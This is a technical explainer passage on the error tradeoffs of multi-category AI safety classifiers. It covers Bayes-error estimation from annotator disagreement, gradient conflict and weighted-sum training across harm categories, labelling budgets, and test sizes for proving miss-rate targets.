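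Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best one response for everyone. Most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas are probably curious or careful, so it is reasonable to explain what not to mix. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. Under the earlier formula for the best threshold, this implies that a miss on such a task is about a million times as bad as a wrongful block.

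Information about the user can change how safe a response is judged to be. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of chatbots' health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the model had no information about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Adding up to five facts about the user to the chatbots' prompts didn't fully close the gap.

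*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied a similar method to 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When the judge was also given what users had revealed in earlier conversations, the share of conversations with high-risk advice rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that looked safe on their own were unsafe for the person asking. For example, advice to fast may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The judge was again a language model, and a list of someone's illnesses may make it more likely to report risks. Still, a safety classifier that reads only the current exchange can't label the advice correctly for both people. In most of the harmful cases, the user's history already contained the information needed to avoid the harm, so giving the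 classifier that history would enlarge the outermost region.

Context that users supply themselves is less useful if they can invent it. If poisoners claim to be nurses as often as nurses do, the claim doesn't help to separate them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes verifying users instead. In an example from biology, users would need an identity check to get moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate to get riskier material, such as details of viral surface proteins. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries. The proposal is untested. It would link people's identities to what they ask and could exclude researchers in countries without the right certificates. A chatbot can also answer an ambiguous request with general information and omit operational details,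 an approach that *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examines.

### Why missing context alone doesn't link categories

Missing context limits a classifier's accuracy in each category, but it creates a tradeoff between categories only if they share a decision or a requirement. Suppose 30 percent of poisoning requests are dosage questions that nurses also ask, word for word, and 20 percent of hacking requests are questions about a program's weaknesses that its defenders also ask. Each type of question makes up 1 percent of harmless requests, and the classifier labels everything else correctly.

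| Form of the decision | Poisoning requests missed | Hacking requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flags, 0.5% false positives in each category | 15% | 10% |
| One verdict, 0.5% wrongful blocks, all on dosage questions | 15% | 20% |
| One verdict, 0.5% wrongful blocks, all on hacking questions | 30% | 10% |
| Either form, if the classifier knows the sender's purpose | 0% | 0% |

With separate flags, the classifier flags a random half of the instances of each ambiguous question. The Pareto front is a corner, but the classifier cannot keep poisoning misses at or below 10 percent, however many hacking misses the operator accepts.

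With one verdict, the operator has to choose which ambiguous question to block, so the Pareto front slopes. Raising the limit on wrongful blocks to 1 percent would again allow miss rates of 15 and 10 percent. Knowing the sender's purpose would remove the slope.

### Estimating errors that no model can avoid

Except in invented examples, nobody knows the true distribution of texts and labels, so developers can only put bounds on the outermost front. Any trained classifier gives an inner bound, because it shows that its error rates are reachable. An outer bound requires an estimate of the errors that no classifier could avoid with the same inputs.

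Disagreement between annotators can be used to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If a share *η* of annotators would call a post hateful, the best guess about a single annotator's label is wrong with probability min(*η*, 1 − *η*). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all posts. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed estimating it directly from such shares. The method doesn't need the texts, which would be convenient for private messages.

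Using only a few annotators per post makes the estimated limit too low. If half of all annotators would call a post hateful, the post should contribute 0.5 to the average. With three annotators, it contributes only 0.25 on average, because they sometimes all agree and otherwise split two to one. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias shrinks quickly as annotators are added if most cases are clear. For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, it shows that the estimate is at most 0.28 percentage points too low on average, whereas the earlier theory allowed an error of 56 points.

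Annotators who see less than the people who set the true labels cause the opposite problem. In the image data, the annotators saw shrunken pictures and were less certain than they would have been with the originals. The estimated limit was higher than the 0.05 percent error rate that a model had already achieved, so it could not be the true limit. Annotators who judge single messages from a longer conversation could mislead a developer in the same way.

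Ushio and colleagues correct the shares using one reliable label per case. Their method preserves the order of the shares, and if that order is right, the estimate approaches the right answer as the number of cases grows. Calibration alone isn't enough to estimate the limit correctly. If half of all posts are hateful and a classifier could recognize every one, giving each post a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but implies that the lowest possible error rate is 50 percent, when it is actually zero. The same problem arises if a developer estimates the limit from a weak model's scores, because the model's uncertainty is then mistaken for ambiguity in the texts.

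Like accuracy, the Bayes error is not very informative about rare harms, because a classifier that never flags anything has a low error rate. But we can use the same annotator shares to compute a category's whole ROC curve. Suppose a large group of annotators reads 1,000 posts, and "hateful" means that a randomly chosen annotator would call the post hateful.

| Posts | Share of annotators who call each post hateful | Expected hateful posts | Expected harmless posts |
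|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 40 | 30% | 12 | 28 |
| 940 | 0% | 0 | 940 |

Flagging only the top 20 posts misses 12 of the 30 hateful ones, or 40 percent, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. Also flagging the next 40 catches all 30 but raises the false positive rate to 3.1 percent. If the false positive rate can't exceed 1 percent, the best classifier misses 29 percent of the hateful posts. If each category has a separate output, a developer could combine such curves for all categories to estimate the whole outermost front. Too few annotators would make the curves look too good, because a small number of votes makes posts seem more clear-cut than they are.

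Ushio and colleagues tested their method on images, language puzzles and peer reviews of research papers, but not on harmful text. Moderation adds a difficulty, because annotators also disagree when a policy is vague or one of them makes a mistake. Better instructions could remove some of that disagreement.

Agreement among annotators doesn't always mean that a classifier can avoid errors. If they all call a dosage question harmless, a classifier can get it right every time under a policy that defines harm by how annotators judge the text. But if the policy defines harm by what the sender plans to do, some errors may be unavoidable, and a developer can find the lowest possible error rate only by learning what fraction of the people who ask the question plan to poison someone.

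## Limited model capacity and conflicting gradients

A classifier with unlimited capacity and a separate output for each category can reach every category's best error rates at once. A real classifier has a limited number of parameters, and its categories share most of them. If it has too few parameters, training it to catch more hate speech can make it miss more weapons requests.

### How categories share a network

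A typical multi-label classifier has two parts. An encoder *g* turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small head *h*ᵢ for each category turns that list into a score:

score for category *i* = *h*ᵢ(*g*(*x*)).

Each category has its own head, but all categories share the encoder, which usually contains most of the parameters. A guard model that generates its answer as text has no separate heads, so its categories share all of its parameters.

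Each category has a loss, which measures how far the classifier's scores are from the labels. Training usually adjusts the parameters to minimize the sum of these losses, or a weighted sum if some categories matter more.

Sharing an encoder across categories saves computation and can improve accuracy, since an encoder that learns slang from hate speech may also get better at recognizing threats. But sharing can also lower accuracy. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which shared networks beat separate ones and others in which they did worse.

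### Too few shared dimensions

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when sharing an encoder forces a tradeoff between tasks in one simple kind of network. The encoder multiplies the input by a matrix to produce *q* numbers, and each of *k* heads, one per task, takes a weighted sum of those numbers to predict a quantity. The loss is the squared error on the training examples. The theorem assumes that no task's best linear prediction is a weighted sum of the other tasks' best linear predictions.

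If *q* is at least *k*, the Pareto front is a single point where every task has its lowest possible loss, because the encoder can use one dimension for each task's best prediction and each head can read its own. If *q* is smaller than *k*, the encoder has too few dimensions for all the predictions, so the tasks compete.

Suppose weapons and hate speech must share one dimension, so that *k* = 2 and *q* = 1. We can picture each category's best predictions as an arrow of length 1, and the shared dimension as a third arrow of length 1 that training can turn. The network reproduces a fraction of each category's best predictions equal to the squared cosine of the angle between that category's arrow and the shared one.

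If the two categories are unrelated, their arrows are at right angles. When the shared arrow is at an angle *θ* to the weapons arrow, the two categories' shares are cos²*θ* and sin²*θ*, which always add up to 1. If the categories have a correlation of 0.8, their arrows are closer together, and pointing the shared arrow halfway between them gives each category a share of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

| Shared dimensions | Shares for weapons and hate speech if unrelated | Shares if the correlation is 0.8 |
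|---|---|---|
| One, devoted to weapons | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.64 |
| One, halfway between | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| One, devoted to hate speech | 0 and 1 | 0.64 and 1 |
| Two | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

A correlation of −0.8 gives the same shares as 0.8, because a head can multiply the shared number by a negative weight. In this model, opposite categories can share a dimension as easily as similar ones, and unrelated categories are the hardest to fit into one.

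Current language models represent a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the classifiers described earlier have between 12 and 28 categories, so the final representation is unlikely to be too narrow. Capacity is more likely to be short in the earlier layers, which have to recognize chemistry, coded insults and veiled threats with a fixed number of parameters. Hu and colleagues note that the single-point result also holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough.

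### Training loss and errors on new texts

The capacity theorem covers training loss, not errors on new texts. A wide network can fit every training label, partly by memorizing examples, and still misclassify texts it hasn't seen. So even if a classifier can minimize training loss for every category at once, it isn't guaranteed to reach each category's best error rates in use.

Training losses can also show a tradeoff that doesn't exist on new data. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into both French and Romanian, and varied the share of training examples from each language. The training losses formed a clear Pareto front, but the losses on test sentences didn't, because one mixture, of roughly 30 and 70 percent, was best for both languages. There were 41 million training examples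 for French and only 610,000 for Romanian, and the test results depended mainly on how well training avoided overfitting the Romanian ones.

### What happens when the network grows

Where a tradeoff appears on new data, a larger network often reduces the errors on both tasks. When Xin and colleagues trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese, they made the network up to four times as deep, which raised its size from 120 to 187 million parameters. Each larger network had a tradeoff front with lower losses for both languages.

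In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained one network to sort pictures in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches, into 345 classes. In a network with a quarter of the standard width, changing the weights of the styles raised accuracy on photographs from 55.6 to 60.4 percent, but lowered it on sketches from 46.6 to 45.0 percent and on infographics from 20.5 to 19.5 percent. Using the standard width with equal weights raised accuracy on all six styles by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. At least part of the loss on sketches was therefore avoidable.

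They also compared shared networks with separate networks of the same size. For photographs and sketches, small shared networks did worse than separate ones, while larger shared networks did better. But sharing didn't always help at the sizes they tried. On a set of indoor images, several shared networks beat the separate network at estimating depth, but none beat it at labelling the objects in the scene.

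### When no single rule suits every group

A simple model can also fail because no rule it can compute works well for every category. Rothblum and Yona formalized this problem in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021). They start with a class *H* of permitted rules, such as all straight-line boundaries, and a list of groups of inputs, which may overlap. If *L*(*f* | *g*) is the error rate of predictor *f* on group *g*, the aim is to find one predictor for which

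*L*(*f* | *g*) ≤ min over *h* in *H* of *L*(*h* | *g*) + *ε* for every group *g*.

The best rule in *H* may differ between groups. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives an example of two overlapping groups of points whose best dividing lines differ sharply. A predictor that isn't restricted to a straight line can still nearly match the best line for each group.

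Suppose the groups are posts in a certain dialect and posts about religion, with best rules *h*₁ and *h*₂. The predictor can use *h*₁ for posts only in the first group, *h*₂ for posts only in the second, and, for posts in both, whichever rule makes fewer errors on them. Neither group then has more errors than under its own best rule. The overlap causes no conflict because each post has the same correct label whichever group we count it in.

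Tosh and Hsu's algorithm, Prepend, builds such a predictor as an ordered list. It starts with the rule that makes the fewest errors overall. It then looks for a group on which some rule in *H* beats the current list by more than a set tolerance, and adds an instruction to the front of the list to use that rule for that group. It repeats this until it finds no such group.

The process has to end, because each new instruction lowers the overall error rate by at least the group's share of the data times the tolerance. If every group contains at least 10 percent of the texts and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, that reduction is at least 0.2 points. Starting from an error rate of 10 percent, Prepend can add at most 50 instructions.

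According to *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024), Rothblum and Yona assumed that *H* contains one rule that is nearly the best for every group. Tosh and Hsu don't need this assumption, but their method requires information about which groups each text belongs to, both in training and in use. That could be difficult to get for dialects, but in a safety classifier the category being scored is always known. If each text-category pair again counts as one case, the categories are groups that don't overlap, and the list amounts to one rule per category, which is the construction behind the product result. Router-and-expert safety classifiers have a similar structure.

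The guarantee is only relative to the best rule in *H*, so if every rule in *H* is poor at detecting hate speech, the predictor may be too. The tolerance *ε* also depends on how many examples each group has. The predictor overcomes the limits of *H* by storing several rules, so it uses more capacity than any one of them.

### Gradient conflict

Training lowers the losses in many small steps. The gradient of a category's loss, **g**ᵢ, lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. If the step has size *η*, the loss of another category *j* changes by about

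−*η* **g**ᵢ · **g**ⱼ,

where the dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. When the inner product is negative, a step that helps category *i* makes category *j* worse. This is gradient conflict, and many researchers have treated it as the cause of tradeoffs in shared networks.

Two goals can be compatible even if their gradients conflict at one training step. For example, suppose a network has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and the losses for weapons and hate speech are *x*² and (*x* + *y*)². Both losses are zero at (0, 0), so the network can minimize both at once. At (1, −3), however, the gradients are (2, 0) and (−4, −4), which conflict because their inner product is −8.

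Ordinary training adds the gradients. With a step size of 0.1, the first step cuts the hate-speech loss from 4 to 1.96 but raises the weapons loss from 1 to 1.44. The weapons loss rises again at the second step, then starts to fall. After six steps it is below its starting value, and after 50 steps both losses are below 0.001. A developer who stopped after two steps would wrongly conclude that the categories trade off.

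Several methods try to avoid these temporary losses. PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If **g**ᵢ · **g**ⱼ is negative, it replaces **g**ᵢ with

**g**ᵢ − (**g**ᵢ · **g**ⱼ / ‖**g**ⱼ‖²) **g**ⱼ,

which is at right angles to **g**ⱼ. It treats **g**ⱼ in the same way and adds the results. In the example, the weapons gradient becomes (1, −1) and the hate-speech gradient becomes (0, −4).

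The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients and steps in the opposite direction. Unless this average is zero, a small enough step lowers every loss. In the example, the weights are 10/13 for the weapons gradient and 3/13 for the hate-speech gradient.

| Method | Combined gradient at (1, −3) | Weapons loss after one step | Hate-speech loss after one step |
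|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | (−2, −4) | 1.44 | 1.96 |
| PCGrad | (1, −5) | 0.81 | 2.56 |
| MGDA | (0.62, −0.92) | 0.88 | 3.88 |

Both special methods lower both losses from their starting values of 1 and 4, although MGDA makes little progress on hate speech. MGDA stops when the shortest average of the gradients is zero. At such a point, called Pareto stationary, no small step can lower every loss at first order. Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but in a neural network a Pareto stationary point may not be on the front, so MGDA can stop while both losses could still be lower.

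PCGrad's protection also weakens with more than two tasks. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that PCGrad corrects each gradient against the others one at a time and in random order, so a later correction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. The paper's method makes each conflicting gradient perpendicular to all the others at once. This difference could matter for a safety classifier with 13 or 28 categories.

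### Conflicts that extra capacity removes

Some conflicts come from a lack of capacity. Suppose a network has only one parameter, *x*, and the two losses are *x*² and (*x* − 1)². Anywhere between 0 and 1, a small step that lowers one loss raises the other, and no training method can make both zero. If the network gains a second parameter, *y*, that affects only the second loss, that loss becomes (*x* + *y* − 1)², and both losses are zero at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

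The inner product of the gradients is −1 both in the small network at *x* = 0.5 and in the larger network at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0. A developer therefore can't use the inner product to determine whether the network has room to satisfy both goals.

Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, similarly distinguish strong conflicts from weak ones. In a strong conflict, the goals themselves compete, as when a fairness rule reduces accuracy. In a weak conflict, the goals may be compatible, but training by small local steps leads to a poor solution. They class training one network for several tasks as a weak conflict. A classifier with a separate output for each harm category fits that description.

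### What gradient conflict predicts

Two experiments found little sign that networks with frequent gradient conflicts perform worse on new data. Such networks should perform worse if gradient conflict caused most of the harm from sharing.

Royer and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, a set of photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as eyeglasses or grey hair. One photograph can have many attributes, so the task resembles multi-label moderation. They varied the learning rate and the network's depth and width, and trained with and without PCGrad. They measured how often the gradients of pairs of tasks conflicted in each pass through the data.

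Frequent gradient conflicts early in training usually accompanied poor performance, as expected of a network that hasn't learned much yet. When conflicts were less frequent, their number did not reliably predict performance. Conflicts often became more common towards the end of training, but the loss kept falling and the final result did not suffer.

Conflict frequency was also a poor indicator of capacity. Changing the learning rate produced about 28 times as much variance in conflict frequency as changing the network's width did on the indoor images, and nearly six times as much on the six styles of picture. Yet network size did affect whether sharing helped. Conflicts between particular pairs may be more informative, because quick doodles stood out among the styles for both their conflicts and their results in shared training.

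In a second experiment in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) varied the amount of conflict more directly. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, into 20 tasks with five classes each, such as telling kinds of fish apart. They chose three target tasks and trained each alongside randomly chosen other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Throughout training, they measured the angle between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient.

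More gradient conflict correlated with worse values on several measures of training, such as how sharply the loss rose when the parameters changed slightly, but had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For the fish task, accuracy was highest with the set of companion tasks that had the most conflict.

Sharing did have large effects in these experiments. Compared with training each category separately, joint training raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for fish and 3.9 for large herbivores, but lowered it by 8.8 for fruit and vegetables and 5.1 for outdoor scenes. Mueller and colleagues found that none of the three training properties they tested, including the sharpness of the loss, could explain which categories gained accuracy and which lost it.

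A simpler test on pictures of clothing supports the same conclusion. Adding a second task with correctly labelled clothing improved accuracy on the first task, while adding one with randomly shuffled labels reduced it. Training measures looked no worse in either case than when the network learned the first task alone. A developer who wants to know whether hate-speech training hurts weapons detection therefore has to count errors on new weapons texts.

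### Weighted sums against special optimizers

The simplest alternative to PCGrad and MGDA is to minimize a weighted sum of the losses and try different weights. Researchers disagree about whether PCGrad and MGDA work better than this.

Kurin and colleagues compared several of these special methods with the plain sum, which weights every task equally. They gave all the methods the same standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early. On a test with pairs of overlapping handwritten digits, no method clearly beat the others. Across all their tests, which included CelebA and simulated robots, no special method consistently beat the plain sum. They suggest that special methods looked better in earlier work partly because these methods reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. Mueller and colleagues agree that special methods can act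 like early stopping, but found that this had little to do with which tasks improved.

Xin and colleagues also tuned the weights. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian), and varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent. With Chinese and German, all five special methods they tested reached tradeoffs that weighted sums had also reached. With Romanian, the special methods did worse on test sentences than the best weighted sum. Most of these methods set their own weights during training, and in most runs those weights barely changed.

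Poor tuning may explain some of the gains reported for special methods. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who try only three widely spaced learning rates. The best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those rates as with the random seed, measured by standard deviation. Repeating an experiment with new seeds would not reveal this problem.

The special methods also slow training, because most need a separate gradient for each task. For two languages, computing these gradients cut the training speed from about 12 to 5 steps per second. With an ordinary weighted sum, Xin and colleagues could train a network four times as deep at about the slower speed, and the deeper network was better at both languages. The slowdown would be greater for a classifier with a dozen or more categories.

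Royer and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The narrow network for six styles of picture reached an average accuracy of 48.0 percent with tuned weights, 46.8 percent with equal weights and 42.8 percent with PCGrad. Special methods such as PCGrad weren't designed for data in which each style has its own pictures. In the main comparison on CelebA, the methods were practically tied, with averages between 91.18 and 91.28 percent.

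### What a weighted sum can miss

Hu and colleagues replied that weighted sums have a limit that tuning can't remove. If the losses are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, each point on the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of weights. But the losses of even a two-layer linear network aren't convex. When such a network has too few shared dimensions, its feasible region consists of several curved surfaces, and the front can have valleys where they meet. Minimizing a weighted sum always gives a point on the slopes rather than one in a valley, although the valley may contain the solutions that serve all tasks about equally well.

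They found the exact condition for avoiding this problem when the network has one shared dimension, or one fewer than the number of tasks. With one shared dimension, weighted sums can reach the entire front only if flipping the signs of some tasks' predictions can leave no pair of tasks negatively correlated. Two tasks always meet this condition, since flipping one turns a negative correlation into a positive one. Three tasks fail it if all three correlations are negative, or if one is negative and the other two are positive. For randomly chosen tasks, the chance of meeting the condition falls rapidly as the number of tasks grows.

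The translation experiments could not have exposed this problem, even with linear networks, because they used only two tasks at a time. Hu and colleagues tested for it using a model with a single shared dimension and three tasks, each predicting the force at one joint of a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random sets of task weights. Nearly all the solutions did well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest, while MGDA found balanced solutions that no weighted sum had reached.

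This result holds for the networks it covers, but a linear network with one shared dimension is much simpler than a modern safety classifier. Hu and colleagues don't dispute Xin and colleagues' measurements, and say nobody has yet explained why weighted sums work so well in large networks. Royer and colleagues also acknowledge the possible gap, but didn't find it a problem in practice.

Randomization can fill in the nonconvex parts of the front. If a system chooses between two trained networks at random for each text, its average losses lie on the straight line between theirs. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses can then reach every point on the resulting front. As before, the drawback is that identical messages can get different scores.

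This dispute may matter more to an operator with a target for each category than to one who wants a good average, because the balanced solutions that weighted sums can miss are often the ones that meet every target. But the network's capacity limits both kinds of method, and a larger network can make new combinations of error rates possible.

### Interference in language models

Research on language models in 2026 has reopened the question, because many safety classifiers are now fine-tuned language models. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with answers that were correct, short and clear. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. They counted a run as interference if the score for one goal fell well below its peak while the score for another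 improved.

The study tested nine existing methods, including weighted sums and MGDA, and one new method. Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy suffered each time. Eighteen of the 19 were on two 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, only the plain weighted sum showed interference, and most methods improved all three goals.

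A control experiment on one Qwen2.5 model suggests that pursuing several goals at once caused most of the drop. The model ended at 53.5 percent correct when trained on accuracy alone and at 35.9 percent when trained on a weighted sum of all three goals. The gradients didn't conflict strongly in the usual sense, so methods that act only when gradients conflict would have had little to correct.

Lu and Jiang propose another warning sign, a negative covariance between the score for one goal and the combined score across several answers to the same prompt. If the covariance is positive, the answers that training favours also tend to do well on that goal, so a small update should improve performance on it. If it is negative, performance on that goal should get worse. On a test of following instructions, helpfulness declined, and its covariance was negative for 42 percent of prompts. In mathematics,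 accuracy fell from its peak even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance.

The paper's method raises a goal's weight when its covariance gets too low. At its strongest setting, the method raised the Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy from 35.8 to 43.5 percent but lowered its score for short answers from 0.96 to 0.86.

Size is unlikely to explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, since Qwen3 is only slightly larger. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy again fell from its peak on every model tested except Qwen3. What a model learned before fine-tuning seems to matter as well as its size. A developer who sees a tradeoff after fine-tuning a guard model should therefore try another base model before concluding that the policy is the cause.

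The best recent support for the special methods comes from a second study, *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight languages, including English and Swahili. In the two models whose gradients it examined, conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, often the earliest or the last. The conflicts were milder in Qwen3 than in a Llama 3 model of the same size, which again suggests that the base model matters.

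Because the conflicts were local, Hoang and colleagues applied MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad to one block of parameters at a time. This also saves memory, as the computer never has to hold a complete gradient for every language. CAGrad looks for the update that most helps the worst-off task while staying close to the average gradient. On the eight training languages, all three methods scored 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points higher, averaged across four benchmarks, than ordinary fine-tuning with equal amounts of data from each language. They also did better on five languages that weren't in the training data.

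These gains are consistent across all four models, but they don't settle the dispute. Using equal amounts of data corresponds to using equal weights, and the comparison didn't include the baseline Xin and colleagues recommend, which is to search for better weights. Some of the improvement may also come from less forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data reduced one Llama model's reading comprehension score from 59.1 to 56.6 percent, while CAGrad kept it at 57.2 percent. Kurin and colleagues argue that special methods work partly by preventing overfitting, which could explain a difference like this.

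## Scarce examples and inconsistent labels

Even a network with enough capacity for every category has to learn each one from labelled texts. Labels cost money, so a developer who buys more examples of weapons requests can afford fewer examples of hate speech. This alone can create a tradeoff between the two categories, but a bigger budget would remove it.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Errors usually fall as the number of training examples grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that a category's miss rate, at a fixed false positive rate, is

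*a* + *b*/√*n*.

Here *n* is the number of examples, *a* is the miss rate the model would reach with unlimited examples, and *b* is larger for categories that are harder to learn. In this invented case, weapons has *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 5, and hate speech has *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 10.

| Weapons examples | Hate-speech examples | Weapons requests missed | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 18% | 52% |
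| 2,500 | 2,500 | 20% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 26% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 15% | 30% |

The classifiers in the first three rows each use 5,000 examples. From the first row to the third, they catch more hate speech but miss more weapons requests. The classifier in the last row uses 20,000 examples and does better than all three in both categories, so the tradeoff depends on the number of examples.

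If *w*ᵢ is the weight of a miss in category *i*, the best division of a fixed budget makes *n*ᵢ proportional to (*w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ)^(2/3). With this division, one more example reduces the weighted misses by the same amount in every category. If the weights are equal, hate speech gets about 3,070 of the 5,000 examples. If a missed weapons request is ten times as bad as a missed instance of hate speech, weapons gets about 3,700.

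Annotators can check one text against every category's rule, so some examples serve several categories, but developers still have to find examples of rare harms. If one text in a thousand is a weapons request, someone would have to read about a million randomly chosen texts to collect 1,000 of them. Developers can instead search with an existing classifier or have a language model write examples, but both methods may miss kinds of request that nobody thought of.

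### Learning many categories from fewer examples

Training a separate model for each harm category removes competition for capacity, but it can make the shortage of data worse because each model learns only from its own category. Work on multi-distribution learning shows how much less data a developer needs when learning from *k* sources, or distributions, together. In a safety classifier, each harm category can be one source.

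The flexibility of the permitted rules is measured by *d*, their VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing points on a page, *d* is 3. Lines can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points aren't in a row, but no set of four points allows every split. The tolerance *ε* is how far the predictor's error may exceed a benchmark, so *ε* = 0.05 allows 5 percentage points. If *L*ᵢ(*f*) is the error rate of predictor *f* on distribution *i* and *H* is the set of permitted rules, the aim is

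max over *i* of *L*ᵢ(*f*) ≤ min over *h* in *H* of (max over *i* of *L*ᵢ(*h*)) + *ε*.

Learning one distribution takes about *d*/*ε*² examples, so learning *k* separately takes about *dk*/*ε*². Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether joint learning could bring the total close to (*d* + *k*)/*ε*². Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that it can, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. Peng (2023) independently proved a nearly identical result in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. With *d* = 1,000, 20 categories and *ε* = 0.05, the formulas give 8 million examples for separate learning and 408,000 for joint learning. The formulas leave out constants, so only the comparison between the two numbers means much.

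The algorithms work like a game between a learner and an opponent. In each round, the learner finds a rule that does well on the current mixture of categories. The opponent then gives more weight to the categories where that rule makes the most errors, so the next examples come mostly from those. The final predictor either picks one of the rules from all the rounds at random or takes their majority vote.

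The saving depends on deciding what to label as training proceeds. Awasthi and colleagues note that the requirement goes back up to about *dk*/*ε*² if the developer collects a fixed dataset in advance. Nobody knows beforehand which categories will be hard to learn, so equal quotas can waste labels on easy ones.

It also depends on choosing among the rules at random or taking their majority vote. The game guarantees good performance only for the rules taken together, and any one of them may do badly on some category. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the output has to be a single deterministic rule from *H*, some problems again require about *dk*/*ε*² examples. A majority vote avoids this requirement because it needn't be a rule in *H*.

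The guarantee is rather weak for an operator with separate targets for each category. Suppose the best single rule has an error rate of 25 percent on hate speech and 10 percent on weapons, while a rule made only for weapons could reach 2 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the guarantee allows errors of up to 30 percent in both categories, because it compares the worst category with the best single rule. Multi-group learning instead compares each group with its own best rule.

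Awasthi and colleagues showed that joint learning needs about as few examples when the predictor can use a different rule for each distribution. A safety classifier with separate outputs can do this, but its error is still compared with that of the best single rule. The guarantee is much more useful if one rule in *H* makes no errors in any category, because every category's error is then at most *ε*. About (*d* + *k*)/*ε* examples are enough in that case, or 20,400 in the example above.

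### Proving that a classifier meets its targets

Developers also need labelled texts for testing. If a classifier misses a fraction *p* of harmful texts, a random sample of *n* harmful texts contains no misses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300, this probability is about 5 percent. A developer who finds no misses among 300 harmful texts can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 percent.

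Making the same claim for 20 categories at once takes more evidence per category. If every category's true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance that at least one would pass its 300-text test by luck would be 63 percent. To keep the risk of any false pass to 5 percent, the developer can limit each category's risk to 0.25 percent. That requires testing about 600 harmful texts per category with no misses, or 12,000 in total.

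A good classifier can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, it has only a 5 percent chance of catching all 600 texts. A larger test can allow some misses. For one category at 95 percent confidence, a developer could use 2,000 harmful texts and accept up to 12 misses. The classifier above would pass that test about 79 percent of the time.

If a harm appears in one text out of a thousand, a developer has to label about 600,000 randomly sampled texts to find 600 harmful ones. Harmless texts are easier to find, but the limits on false positives can be much lower. The earlier example of 90 percent precision at a base rate of 0.1 percent required a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, and confirming that rate takes about 30,000 harmless texts with none flagged. A classifier may therefore meet all its targets even if its developer can't afford to prove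 it. If the developer spends the testing budget on weapons, the hate-speech target may remain unproven even though the classifier itself has no tradeoff between the two.

### Paired examples in HaloGuard 1.0

*HaloGuard 1.0*, a technical report published in July 2026, describes an attempt to solve several of these problems through the choice of training data. In it, Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin of the company Astroware AI evaluate their own product, a guard model for prompts with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

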